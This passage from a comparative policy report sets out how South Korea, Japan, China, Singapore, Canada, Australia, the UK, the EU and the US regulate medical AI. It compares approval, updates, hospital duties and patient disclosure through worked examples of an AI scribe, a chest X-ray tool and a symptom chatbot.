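On the day the Act took effect, the MFDS published guidelines on approving medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Shin & Kim's *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025) calls them the world's first. The guidelines set separate criteria for products that contain a medical foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) and products that use one without containing it. This distinction is useful because a company that relies on someone else's model may not know when that model changes.

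The guidelines explain how to prepare an application, with examples, and how to assess performance and manage risks throughout a product's life. According to *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the hazards include invented content, inconsistent answers, failure to show uncertainty and changes in the data over time, any of which could affect an AI scribe.

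The guidelines don't bind companies, and listing hazards is much easier than writing tests for them. In its October 2024 plan for the Act, the MFDS acknowledged that generative AI products themselves are difficult to evaluate, and said it would focus on companies' responsibilities and management systems. Still, makers in Korea had official advice on how to apply for approval 19 months before the FDA published a discussion paper on the same subject.

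### How does the AI Basic Act fit in?

A second Korean law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it covers AI in every industry. Suppliers of "high-impact" AI must also manage risks, explain results as far as technically feasible, protect users, assign people to oversee the system and keep records.

Very little healthcare AI seems to qualify as high-impact under Korea's law in practice, although RegDesk, a company that sells compliance software, wrote that the law classifies healthcare AI that way. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) explains that government guidelines limit the category to Class 4 devices, the riskiest in Korea, and to health services in which professionals can't actively intervene. A stroke tool would probably fall outside the category if a radiologist checks every result.

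Even a maker of high-impact AI may have little more to do, because the decree that implements the AI law exempts digital medical products from some or all of the high-impact duties if their makers comply with the Digital Medical Products Act. This avoids much of the duplication that device makers complain about in the EU, but it also means the AI law adds little protection for patients. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, so a court could still interpret "high-impact" more broadly.

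Enforcement is also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is small for a large company. The government has mostly suspended investigations and fines for the first year, except in serious cases such as a death.

### What do Korean hospitals have to do?

The AI Basic Act imposes duties on businesses that develop or supply AI. It mainly protects "users", and under the government's guidelines an organisation that deploys AI in its own work counts as a user. The supplier of a tool for reading scans must therefore protect the hospital that buys it. The patient isn't a user, so the law doesn't require anyone to tell her about the AI.

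The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported the same problem in the draft decree, under which hospitals would not have to explain their use of AI in diagnosis. However, someone at home who asks a generative chatbot about chest pain would count as a user in Korea, and the company would have to say that the service uses AI. The EU will instead require hospitals to oversee and monitor high-risk AI.

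Park, who teaches law at Seoul National University, argues that this arrangement puts responsibility in the wrong place, because organisations that deploy AI often have substantial control over how it works in practice. He isn't neutral, since he has campaigned for changes and led the drafting of a proposal for them. But his argument applies well to healthcare, because only the hospital knows that it has changed its scanners. A presidential council has since called for amendments to the law, so Korea may still put duties on hospitals.

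The Digital Medical Products Act doesn't fill this gap. Its business duties fall mainly on makers and importers, and it has no chapter on how hospitals choose, monitor or stop using AI. Its labels may help a hospital make these decisions, but only if someone reads them. The Act also doesn't cover the use of health data that digital devices generate, which *Digital Healthcare 2025* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes as a widely recognised gap.

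In 2026, Korea was still planning its policy on AI in healthcare. On 30 April, its health ministry and a government research institute held the first expert meeting on a national strategy to use AI to address regional gaps in care and staff shortages, according to KIHASA's *인공지능(AI)으로 지역·필수·공공의료 공백 메운다* (2026). The UK had just finished its public workshops, so the two countries were at a similarly early stage on this part of the problem.

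It is also unclear whether the doctor, the developer or the company providing the service should be liable for harm, according to another part of the Chambers guide *Digital Healthcare 2025*. The lawyer Lee (2026), in *AI 기본법 시행 이후 헬스케어 기업의 전략적 변곡점*, expects Korean courts to ask whether a doctor had real control over a decision, not just whether the doctor pressed an approval button. If they do, a maker could not avoid liability just by adding such a button.

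### Is Korea's framework comprehensive?

Chung and colleagues call Korea's Digital Medical Products Act the world's first comprehensive law on digital medical products. Lee and colleagues more cautiously call it one of the first comprehensive statutory frameworks for medical AI that changes over time. Both groups work in Korea, and Chung and colleagues compared the law with those of only four other countries, so they can't establish that Korea was first. But the UK's claim is false if any country had such rules before the UK, whether or not Korea was the first.

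Korea has a strong claim to a comprehensive framework for products. Its law covers approval, updates, labels, evidence gathered during use and even some wellness products, and regulators can enforce it. The framework is clearly not comprehensive for hospitals and patients. The UK has plans for hospitals but has not turned them into rules, so they don't support its claim to be first. Judged by the law in force in October 2026, Korea was ahead of the UK.

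### Japan already approves some software in two stages

Japan has the closest parallel to staged authorisation. According to Chung and colleagues, a government programme revised in September 2023 lets the regulator give medical software a first approval once the maker has confirmed that it is safe. The maker then provides more clinical evidence to get a second approval. For example, a company might first sell software that measures a patient's tremor, and later seek approval to claim that using it improves treatment.

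The UK Commission plans a supervised start in well-prepared hospitals, which could protect patients better than a first approval with no such limits. But Japan has already had to decide how much evidence is enough for each stage, something the MHRA has not yet had to do. The MHRA could learn from products that passed Japan's first stage but never reached the second.

Japan was also early to let makers agree updates in advance. In 2019 it amended its main law on medicines and devices to create a system called IDATEN, which started in September 2020. A maker submits a plan for future changes, and once the authorities have confirmed the plan, the maker only has to notify them of those changes instead of seeking a new approval. Japan had a legal basis for these plans more than two years before the US did.

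Japan's rules cover hospitals in less detail. In December 2018 the health ministry told doctors that they remain responsible for the final decision when they use AI to support diagnosis or treatment. That instruction doesn't help a doctor whose hospital bought a poor tool. Park notes that Japan's general AI law of 2025 relies on guidance and cooperation rather than penalties.

Industry has written some of the missing guidance. INNERVISION (2026), a Japanese medical imaging magazine, describes the Japan Digital Health Alliance's guide to generative AI for healthcare businesses. The alliance has about 100 member companies. Companies may follow their peers' advice more readily than a regulator's, but they can ignore it without penalty.

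### China restricts what AI may do in care

China regulates AI devices under its binding medical device regulations, which it revised in 2021. Guidelines published that July put software that supports doctors' decisions in Class III, the highest class, if its algorithm is not yet well established in medical use. The MHRA once consulted on an "airlock classification rule", which would have applied a similar principle to software with poorly understood risks.

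In March 2022 China added guidelines on what makers of AI devices must submit. Most changes to the algorithm itself count as major, while retraining on new data does so only if it significantly changes the measured performance. However, AI Airlock found that the technical type of an update can be a poor guide to how much it matters.

Some Chinese rules apply directly to care. Since 2022, trial rules for online clinics have barred AI from replacing a doctor in diagnosis or treatment and from generating prescriptions automatically. A pilot like Utah's, in which AI prescribes acne treatments, would conflict with them. The rules protect patients from AI working without a doctor, but may also stop a safe system from helping people who can't easily see one.

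China has also made binding rules for particular kinds of AI that apply across industries. Park lists measures on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of synthetic content, which took effect between March 2022 and September 2025. The generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public and so can cover health chatbots. Under these measures, companies must take effective steps to make the output of their services more accurate and reliable. This duty is vague, but it goes further than requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is AI.

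In November 2025, China's health commission and other government bodies published a plan to promote and regulate AI in healthcare, with goals up to 2030. Like the UK's response to the Commission, the plan still depends on later measures. The UK could claim to be first only if plans count as well as laws, and China's plan came almost a year before the UK's response.

### Singapore gave hospitals their own guidelines

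Singapore probably came closest to the UK's shared-responsibility model. In October 2021 its health ministry, device regulator and public health IT agency published the AI in Healthcare Guidelines, with separate recommendations for developers and for "implementers" such as hospitals. The guidelines advise hospitals on how to oversee AI, test it before use and monitor its performance.

The guidelines set out good practice and are not legally binding. Singapore's binding rules are in the Health Products Act and its device regulations, which mainly cover companies that make or supply devices. A Singaporean hospital that never checked its AI tool would be ignoring official advice but might not be breaking any AI-specific rule. The UK could go further by making readiness checks a condition of NHS funding, but Singapore had already divided up the responsibilities in its guidelines five years before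 the Commission reported.

Taiwan's health ministry similarly issued guidelines on generative AI for hospitals and clinics on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Lee and Li. They cover the drafting of medical records, clinical decision support, administrative documents and communication with patients. The ministry offers them "for reference", but they cover administrative tools that the UK's device rules may miss.

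### Canada and Australia

Canada's device regulator, Health Canada, published its final guidance on machine learning devices in February 2025. It sets out what makers should submit about data, testing and monitoring. Makers can also include a predetermined change control plan in a licence application. The guidance is meant for makers, not hospitals, and isn't binding, though the underlying device regulations are. Canada had also planned a general law on high-impact AI, but the bill expired when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Park says the bill strongly influenced Korea's law, which took the term "high-impact AI" from it.

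Australia changed its risk classes for medical software in February 2021. The new rules put more diagnostic software in higher classes, depending on how serious the disease is and whether the software informs a doctor or gives a diagnosis itself. The UK won't start consulting on such a change until 2027. In July 2025 Australia's regulator concluded that its device framework was largely suitable for AI but needed some clearer definitions. It also said an AI scribe that suggests a diagnosis or treatment is a medical device. A month later the national body for healthcare quality published guidance for clinicians on using AI safely, which created no new legal duty.

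The table gives the main instruments in each country.

| Country | Instrument | Date | Binding? | Does it reach hospitals and clinicians? | Does it reach patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Digital Medical Products Act | January 2025 | Yes | Few direct duties | Mostly through safer products |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Yes, but fines mostly suspended | Protects hospitals as users | Only if they use the AI themselves |
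| Japan | Change plans (IDATEN) | September 2020 | Yes | No | No new rights |
| Japan | Two-stage approval | September 2023 | Approval is binding, the programme is policy | No | Earlier access |
| China | AI device guidelines | 2021–22 | No, but they explain binding law | No | No new rights |
| China | Online care rules | 2022 | Yes, on a trial basis | Yes | A doctor must make the decision |
| China | Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes | Not specifically | Cover public chatbots |
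| Singapore | AI in Healthcare Guidelines | October 2021 | No | Yes | Indirectly |
| Canada | Machine learning device guidance | February 2025 | No | No | No new rights |
| Australia | Software classification rules | February 2021 | Yes | No | No new rights |
| Australia | Advice on clinical use of AI | August 2025 | No | Yes | Through their clinicians |

### What had regulators already agreed?

The UK helped set out many of the ideas that the Commission later recommended. In October 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Under these principles, makers should keep test data separate from training data, use data that represent the intended patients, and monitor products after release. Another principle is to judge how well the clinician and the AI perform together. A tool that is accurate by itself could fail this test if it raises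 so many alarms that doctors start to ignore them.

The three regulators agreed five principles for predetermined change control plans in October 2023. A plan should be focused, transparent, and based on risk and evidence, and it should cover the product's whole life. In June 2024 they added principles on what makers should tell the people who use or are affected by their devices.

None of these documents binds a company. They allow regulators to ask for similar evidence without passing the same laws, so a maker may not have to prepare a completely different application for each country. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators coordinate their rules, published its own principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. Kwon says Korea's new system reflects the forum's work on machine learning and change control. Korea therefore put some ideas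 that the UK had helped to develop into law before the UK did.

Most of the proposals in the Commission's chapter on lifecycle regulation had precedents elsewhere. Change plans, representative data, human factors and monitoring after sale were all in international principles by 2023, and Japan was already using two-stage approval. The Commission's proposals for healthcare providers are less common, although Singapore had some of them. None of the instruments in the table creates a system of redress for patients harmed by healthcare AI, so the UK's intention to work on one is more distinctive than its proposals for updating devices. But it is one of the least developed parts of the UK's plan.

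A survey published in November 2025 by the World Health Organization's European office found that four of the 50 participating countries had a national strategy specifically for AI in health, and seven more were preparing one. Fewer than one in ten had standards on who is liable when healthcare AI causes harm, and 43 named legal uncertainty as a barrier to using it.

These figures suggest the UK's plan is unusual in its region. But the survey did not cover Korea, Japan or Singapore, and a country can have binding rules without a health AI strategy. EU device law, for example, already applied in every member state, though most had no such strategy.

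## How would the same product be treated under each set of rules?

An AI scribe that suggests diagnoses needs an outside check before sale in Great Britain and the EU, but in the US it might reach doctors without any FDA review. This section compares how each system would treat three invented products: a scribe, a tool for reading chest X-rays and a chatbot that discusses symptoms. Some of the answers are settled law, but others are inferences because regulators have rarely published a decision on exactly these kinds of product.

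### A scribe that only drafts notes

Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe that turns each consultation into a draft note, which the doctor corrects and saves. In Great Britain this is not a medical device. The MHRA's guidance of 29 July, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), gives five examples of scribes outside device law: those that produce transcripts, summaries, entries for structured lists such as current medicines, suggested clinical codes, and draft letters or discharge summaries.

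The scribe's output has to closely follow what people said. The scribe can suggest the code for asthma if the doctor mentioned asthma, but not if it inferred asthma from a patient's description of wheezing. It can copy facts from the patient's record into a letter, but it can't add a recommendation. In all five examples, a clinician reviews the result.

Nobody outside the company has to check such a product before sale. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only does a preliminary check that their submissions are complete. This leaves much of the checking to the hospital. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a hospital needs a clinical safety officer, a safety case, a log of hazards and a privacy assessment. It should also collect its own data on the scribe's accuracy and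 confirm that the scribe works for people with different accents.

Patients in England should learn beforehand what the scribe records, what it produces and who will use the result, and have a chance to object. A chance to object is a weaker protection than the explicit consent that most people in Healthwatch England's poll wanted, because a patient who has just sat down with a doctor may be reluctant to object.

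The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) complained that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them. The MHRA's own examples support this. An AI scribe that only summarises is outside device law, but an identical one becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The RCP also argued that a summary which informs a diagnosis is effectively decision support. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed at the reliance on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess.

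The critics are right that these scribes carry a risk, since a doctor who reads a summary that leaves out a patient's chest pain could miss a heart problem. But treating scribes as devices would not necessarily have brought an outside check, because many would probably have gone into Class I. The main gain would have been that makers had to report serious incidents to the MHRA. HSSIB, the safety investigator, has begun investigating scribes in hospitals and considers their safety implications not fully understood.

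The MHRA could still change its position after its 2027 consultation, but officials don't seem to expect a big change for drafting scribes. NHS England and the MHRA wrote in a letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that the new guidance reflected the Commission's recommendation for a "clear, risk-proportionate approach". They sent the letter six weeks before the Commission published its report.

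The scribe is probably not a device in the EU either, because the EU's definition also depends on a medical purpose. The answer is a little less certain there, because EU guidance readily excludes software that only stores, sends or searches data, and a language model that rewrites a consultation does more than that. The MHRA's guidance doesn't cover Northern Ireland, so a hospital in Belfast can't simply rely on it.

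In the US, drafting notes seems to fit the exclusions for administrative software and patient records, so the FDA would probably not review the scribe. General recording laws would still require some patients' consent. California, for example, requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The scribe would probably also fall outside South Korea's device law because it has no medical purpose.

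### What changes when the scribe suggests a diagnosis?

If the maker adds a button that lists likely diagnoses, the scribe becomes a medical device in Great Britain, even with a warning beside the button that doctors shouldn't rely on it. The MHRA doesn't accept a general disclaimer when the rest of the product, or its advertising, implies a medical use.

The scribe would usually be in Class IIa, so an approved or notified body would have to assess it. In the MHRA's view, software counts as direct diagnosis if its maker claims that it supports clinicians in diagnostic tasks, so it would be hard to argue for Class I. A button that suggested only treatments might still be in Class I, because the rule is about diagnosis.

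The button could arrive in an ordinary software update. The maker should consider device law every time it changes the product, and NHS England expects hospitals to have a process for reviewing new functions. Without one, a hospital might not learn about the button until a doctor mentions it. NHS England also wants hospitals' contracts to include rights to check performance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates its AI model.

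A scribe can also go beyond its purpose by accident, as TORTUS seemed to in the AI Airlock tests. The MHRA says unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose, although makers should design their products to prevent them. A maker may therefore not need a certificate for a scribe that sometimes invents a diagnosis, though it needs one if it offers a diagnosis button. This is a reasonable reading of the law, since every language model makes some mistakes. But an invented diagnosis could be more dangerous than one the doctor asked for, because the doctor isn't expecting it.

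The EU would put the scribe in Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong diagnosis could do. A notified body would assess it before sale. From August 2028 the hospital would also have to assign trained staff to oversee it.

American law might exclude the same button from device regulation, as clinical decision support, if the doctor can independently review the scribe's reasons. If the scribe gives a diagnosis with no reasons, it is probably a device and needs the FDA's permission, though the FDA has said it will ease enforcement for some software of this kind. A British and an American hospital could therefore use the same scribe, but only the British one could be sure that an outside assessor had examined it.

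In South Korea, the scribe would probably count as a digital medical device. The MFDS would decide its class case by case, and the maker could follow the ministry's guidelines on generative AI when applying.

### An X-ray tool with four updates a year

Suppose a tool marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays, and a radiologist confirms or rejects each one. Its maker plans an update every three months. In January it will retrain the model on more images, and in April it will adapt the tool to a new make of scanner. In July it will extend the tool to mark collapsed lungs as well. In October it will let the tool clear normal X-rays without a radiologist.

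According to HTN, the Commission regards regular updating as best practice and found that the current British framework does not easily allow it. The tool is probably in Class IIa, because it gives the radiologist decisive information. The maker has to judge whether each update is significant enough to submit to its approved body. The January update probably isn't, if the tool has the same purpose and performs at least as well as before. April's is harder to judge. July's and October's change what the tool is for, so both would need a fresh review.

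Under the accepted recommendations, the maker could use a change control plan to agree January's and April's updates in advance. July's update would probably fall outside the plan, and so should October's, because it removes the radiologist's check. The MHRA has not yet decided what a plan may include.

These British plans may not help most makers, because they cover only devices that an approved body oversees. If the tool has a CE mark instead, its updates would follow EU law even if every hospital using it were in England.

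In the EU the tool is probably in Class IIb, since a missed cancer could lead to a serious decline in someone's health. The maker must tell its notified body about substantial changes, and the body decides what to check. The July and October updates would almost certainly count as substantial. The AI Act's allowance for planned changes applies only to assessments under that Act, so it won't remove this requirement.

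With frequent updates, the tool could also lose the AI Act's exemption for devices already on sale by August 2028. January's retraining might not be a significant enough change to end the exemption, but adding detection of collapsed lungs probably would be.

In the US the tool would probably be in Class II and use the 510(k) route. Without a change control plan, any update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application. If the maker applied on 1 January and the review took the 2024 median of 151 days, clearance would come around 1 June, two months after the maker wanted to release April's version.

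With an authorised plan, the maker could release the January and April versions as soon as each passed the agreed tests. The July version would need a new application because it gives the tool a new use. The October version would also need one, and might have to take the longer De Novo route if the FDA had never cleared a similar tool to work without a radiologist.

South Korea would probably reach similar results. A change management plan could cover the first two updates, but the last two would probably need approval.

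If a hospital installs the new scanner in February, the tool will read that scanner's images for two months before the maker adapts the tool in April. In England, the hospital should revisit its safety case. The Commission's proposed contracts and the EU's AI Act would require more of hospitals, but American and Korean hospitals have no comparable duty specific to AI.

Patients would rarely know that any of this had happened. A patient could not learn from the disclosure that Texas requires, or from a general notice in a British X-ray department, whether the January or April version had analysed her scan.

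### A chatbot that discusses symptoms

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on another firm's general-purpose model and advertises it in three ways: as a chatbot that answers questions about anything, as one that explains health conditions in plain language, and as one that tells people what is wrong when they describe their symptoms. In all three cases, the same model would give the same reply to a question about chest pain.

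In Great Britain the general chatbot is not a medical device. The health encyclopedia probably isn't either, as long as it only gives reference information. The symptom checker is a device, probably in Class IIa. The MHRA notes that when members of the public use a product, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis. This stricter reading makes sense because a doctor can recognise a poor suggestion more easily than someone alone at home.

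The MHRA looks for a product's purpose in its labels, instructions, website and adverts as well as its terms of use, so the company can't settle the matter in the terms alone. The MHRA also tells makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way they present a product. If an advert for the general chatbot showed a parent asking about a child's rash and getting a diagnosis, the MHRA could argue that the company had claimed a medical purpose.

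It makes sense to consider purpose, because if any software that could discuss symptoms were a device, the law might cover search engines and word processors. But the test also rewards companies for saying less. The company with the symptom checker needs a certificate and must report serious incidents, while a competitor can offer the same answers without medical claims and avoid both requirements.

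The Commission's "function-based approach" might close this gap, but the government hasn't decided what the phrase means. The MHRA and the FDA haven't settled how to regulate such products either. In October 2026 their officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

The EU would put the symptom checker in Class IIa or higher, and advice about chest pain could justify a much higher class. The general chatbot would stay outside medical device law, but both products must tell people that they are talking to AI. South Korea makes a similar distinction and also requires this disclosure.

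In the US, software that advises patients doesn't qualify for the decision support exclusion, so the symptom checker would be a device. However, the FDA has long chosen not to enforce device rules against simple symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. It is unclear whether the FDA would treat a chatbot that can generate almost any answer the same way. If it didn't, the chatbot's maker would need FDA authorization, which no generative AI device had received by June 2026.

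Updates are awkward because another firm controls the underlying model. If that firm replaces the model, the maker of the symptom checker must check whether its product is still safe and may need a new review. The maker could avoid unexpected changes by insisting on a fixed version, but then it might miss improvements. Nobody reviews the same change to the general chatbot under device law.

No hospital has a duty to supervise how people use these chatbots at home. If an NHS trust in England put one on its website, the clinical safety standards would apply whether or not the chatbot counted as a medical device.

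### The results side by side

In the table, S marks settled law or a regulator's published reading of it, I marks an inference from a rule, and U marks something the UK has not yet decided. EU duties shown with a date are law but do not apply yet. "Great Britain" excludes Northern Ireland, where the rules in the EU column determine whether a product is a device and who checks it.

| Product and question | Great Britain today | Great Britain under the recommendations | EU | US | South Korea |
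|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting scribe: device and class | Not a device (S) | Consultation in 2027 (U) | Probably not a device (I) | Probably not a device (I) | Probably not a device (I) |
| Check before sale | No outside check (S) | Depends on device status (U) | None under device law (I) | No FDA review (I) | None under device law (I) |
| Updates | Maker reconsiders device status each time (S) | Depends on device status (U) | Maker reconsiders device status (I) | Maker reconsiders device status (I) | Maker reconsiders device status (I) |
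| Hospital's duties | In England, safety case and monitoring (S) | Readiness checks and contract terms (U) | Support staff's AI literacy, protect data (S) | Protect patients' privacy (S) | Protect patients' privacy (S) |
| What the patient hears | In England, how it works, with a chance to object (S) | "Proportionate" information (U) | How the hospital uses their data (S) | Varies by state (S) | No AI-specific notice (I) |
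| Scribe that suggests diagnoses: device and class | Device (S), usually Class IIa (I) | Device, class under review (U) | Class IIa or higher (S) | Excluded if the doctor can review its reasons (S), otherwise probably Class II (I) | Device, MFDS sets the class (I) |
| Check before sale | Approved or notified body (I) | Possibly a supervised start (U) | Notified body (S) | FDA, unless excluded (S) | MFDS or a body acting for it (I) |
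| Updates | Fresh review if significant (S) | Some agreed in advance (U) | Notified body reviews substantial changes (S) | If a device, new application or agreed plan (S) | Approval for major changes, or agreed plan (S) |
| Hospital's duties | As above, and confirm certification (S) | Readiness checks and contract terms (U) | Oversight and monitoring from August 2028 (S) | Look for discrimination (S) | Few direct duties (S) |
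| What the patient hears | In England, as for the drafting scribe (S) | "Proportionate" information (U) | How the hospital uses their data (S) | Varies by state (S) | No AI-specific notice (I) |
| X-ray tool: device and class | Class IIa (I) | Class under review (U) | Probably Class IIb (I) | Probably Class II (I) | Device, MFDS sets the class (S) |
| Check before sale | Approved or notified body (I) | Possibly a supervised start (U) | Notified body (S) | FDA (S) | MFDS or a body acting for it (I) |
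| Which updates need fresh review | July and October, perhaps April (I) | Probably July and October (U) | July and October, perhaps April (I) | With a plan, July and October (I) | With a plan, July and October (I) |
| Hospital's duties | In England, safety case (S) | Tell the maker about new scanners (U) | Suitable images and monitoring from August 2028 (S) | Look for discrimination (S) | Few direct duties (S) |
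| What the patient hears | No general AI notice (I) | "Proportionate" information (U) | No general AI notice (S) | Varies by state (S) | No AI-specific notice (I) |
| Symptom chatbot: device and class | Device (S), probably Class IIa (I) | Class under review (U) | Class IIa or higher (I) | Device, class unclear (I) | Device, MFDS sets the class (I) |
| Check before sale | Approved or notified body (I) | Possibly a supervised start (U) | Notified body (I) | FDA, unless it chooses not to enforce (I) | MFDS or a body acting for it (I) |
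| Updates | Fresh review if significant (S) | Some agreed in advance (U) | Notified body reviews substantial changes (S) | New application or agreed plan (I) | Approval for major changes, or agreed plan (S) |
| Hospital's duties | None for home use (I) | None proposed for home use (I) | None for home use (I) | None for home use (I) | None for home use (I) |
| What the user hears | No general duty to say it is AI (I) | "Proportionate" information may not reach home users (U) | That it is AI (S) | Varies by state (S) | That it is AI (S) |
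| Same chatbot with no medical claim: device? | No (S) | Perhaps, under a function-based approach (U) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) |
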